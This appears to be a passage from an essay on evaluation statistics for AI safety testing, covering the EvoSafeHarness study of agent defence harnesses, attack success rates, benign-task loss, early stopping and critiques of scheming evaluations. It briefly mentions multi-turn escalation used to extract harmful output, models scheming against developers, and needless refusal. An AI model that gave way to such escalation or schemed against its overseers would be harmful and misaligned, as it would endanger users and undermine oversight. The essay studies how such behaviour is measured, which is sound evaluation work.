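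Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* lists three priorities from Anthropic's November 2026 recommendations for safety tests. Evaluators should define what they are measuring before testing, check AI judges against human experts, and report uncertainty so that readers can tell an improvement from noise. Anthropic also asks them to measure both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones, and to document their settings. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks grant applicants to state what counts as a pass and to treat both harm and needless refusal as failures.

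Two systems that tie on single-prompt tests could still differ in longer conversations. A model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth, because people often extract harmful information by escalating gradually.

Anthropic also reports that, after its own incidents, it hardened its test environments and temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access. A predecessor's old score may therefore come from different test conditions than the new model's score, which is another reason to rerun the baseline.

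*EvoSafeHarness* already follows much of this advice. Li and colleagues report benign and attack results separately, use held-out tasks, give intervals and describe their settings. Their conclusion from the benign intervals was still too reassuring. Reporting uncertainty lets readers catch this mistake, but to avoid it, a developer needs to set a margin for acceptable benign loss and run enough tasks to test whether the loss stays within it.

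Miller wrote in 2024 that the literature on evaluations had largely ignored what other sciences know about analysing and planning experiments. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute found that many tests of whether models scheme against their users or developers relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. Defenders of those tests reply that extreme examples help identify real dangers. That is fair if the aim is to show that a behaviour can occur, but a claim that one model schemes less than another needs a control. Both criticisms are expert judgements and don't measure how many papers report uncertainty.

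### When lighter statistics are enough

Developers have reasons to use fewer items and simpler rules. They may test dozens of changes a week, each agent task can take many model calls, and every new task needs an environment and a reliable check. A test that takes a month could also delay a fix for a known weakness.

In *EvoSafeHarness*, Li and colleagues replayed 22 searches, containing 93 candidate harnesses, using staged testing that stopped weak candidates early and reused earlier results. This cut evaluation tokens by 43.6% and the recorded cost from $183 to $104, and it chose the same harness as full testing in every search. Much of the saving probably came from not rerunning tasks. For a candidate that reaches the last stage, reusing results cuts the number of task runs by a third, from 45 (3, then 12, then 30) to 30.

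Early stopping and full testing never disagreed in 22 searches, which is encouraging, but the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 13%, and 16 of the 22 searches used the same model. Full testing here means running the same 30 search tasks that gave misleading rankings of the telecom and file harnesses. The replay shows that early stopping loses little compared with running all 30 tasks, but it doesn't show that either method finds the best harness.

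Simple statistics are easiest to justify when effects are large. When a harness cuts successful attacks from 51 to one, McNemar's test and an unpaired test lead to the same decision. Some losses in performance on benign tasks are just as clear. Progent, an existing defence that Li and colleagues also tested, had an attack success rate close to that of their harnesses, but its pass rate on benign tasks averaged 56.4%, compared with 79.8% for the harnesses. No plausible correction would remove a 23-point gap across 450 tasks.

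Even when a change has a large effect on attacks, the test on benign tasks needs to be large, because the performance loss a developer needs to rule out there is usually only a few points. A small test also can't show an improvement when the baseline already resists nearly every attack, as Sonnet 4.6 did in finance and telecom.

Running a few hundred more benign tasks would probably have cost Li and colleagues little compared with writing them. Their log records $329 for about 59,000 calls to the models they tested, covering searches, baselines and final tests, although it omits some charges and the real bill was higher. A developer can spread the writing across releases by adding ordinary user requests to the benign set each time and keeping them for the next comparison. Anthropic describes a related arrangement at Descript, which makes a video-editing agent and runs one set of tests to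 measure quality and another to catch regressions. A safety team can similarly use a small, fast set to guide daily work and a larger one that nobody tunes against to decide what to release.
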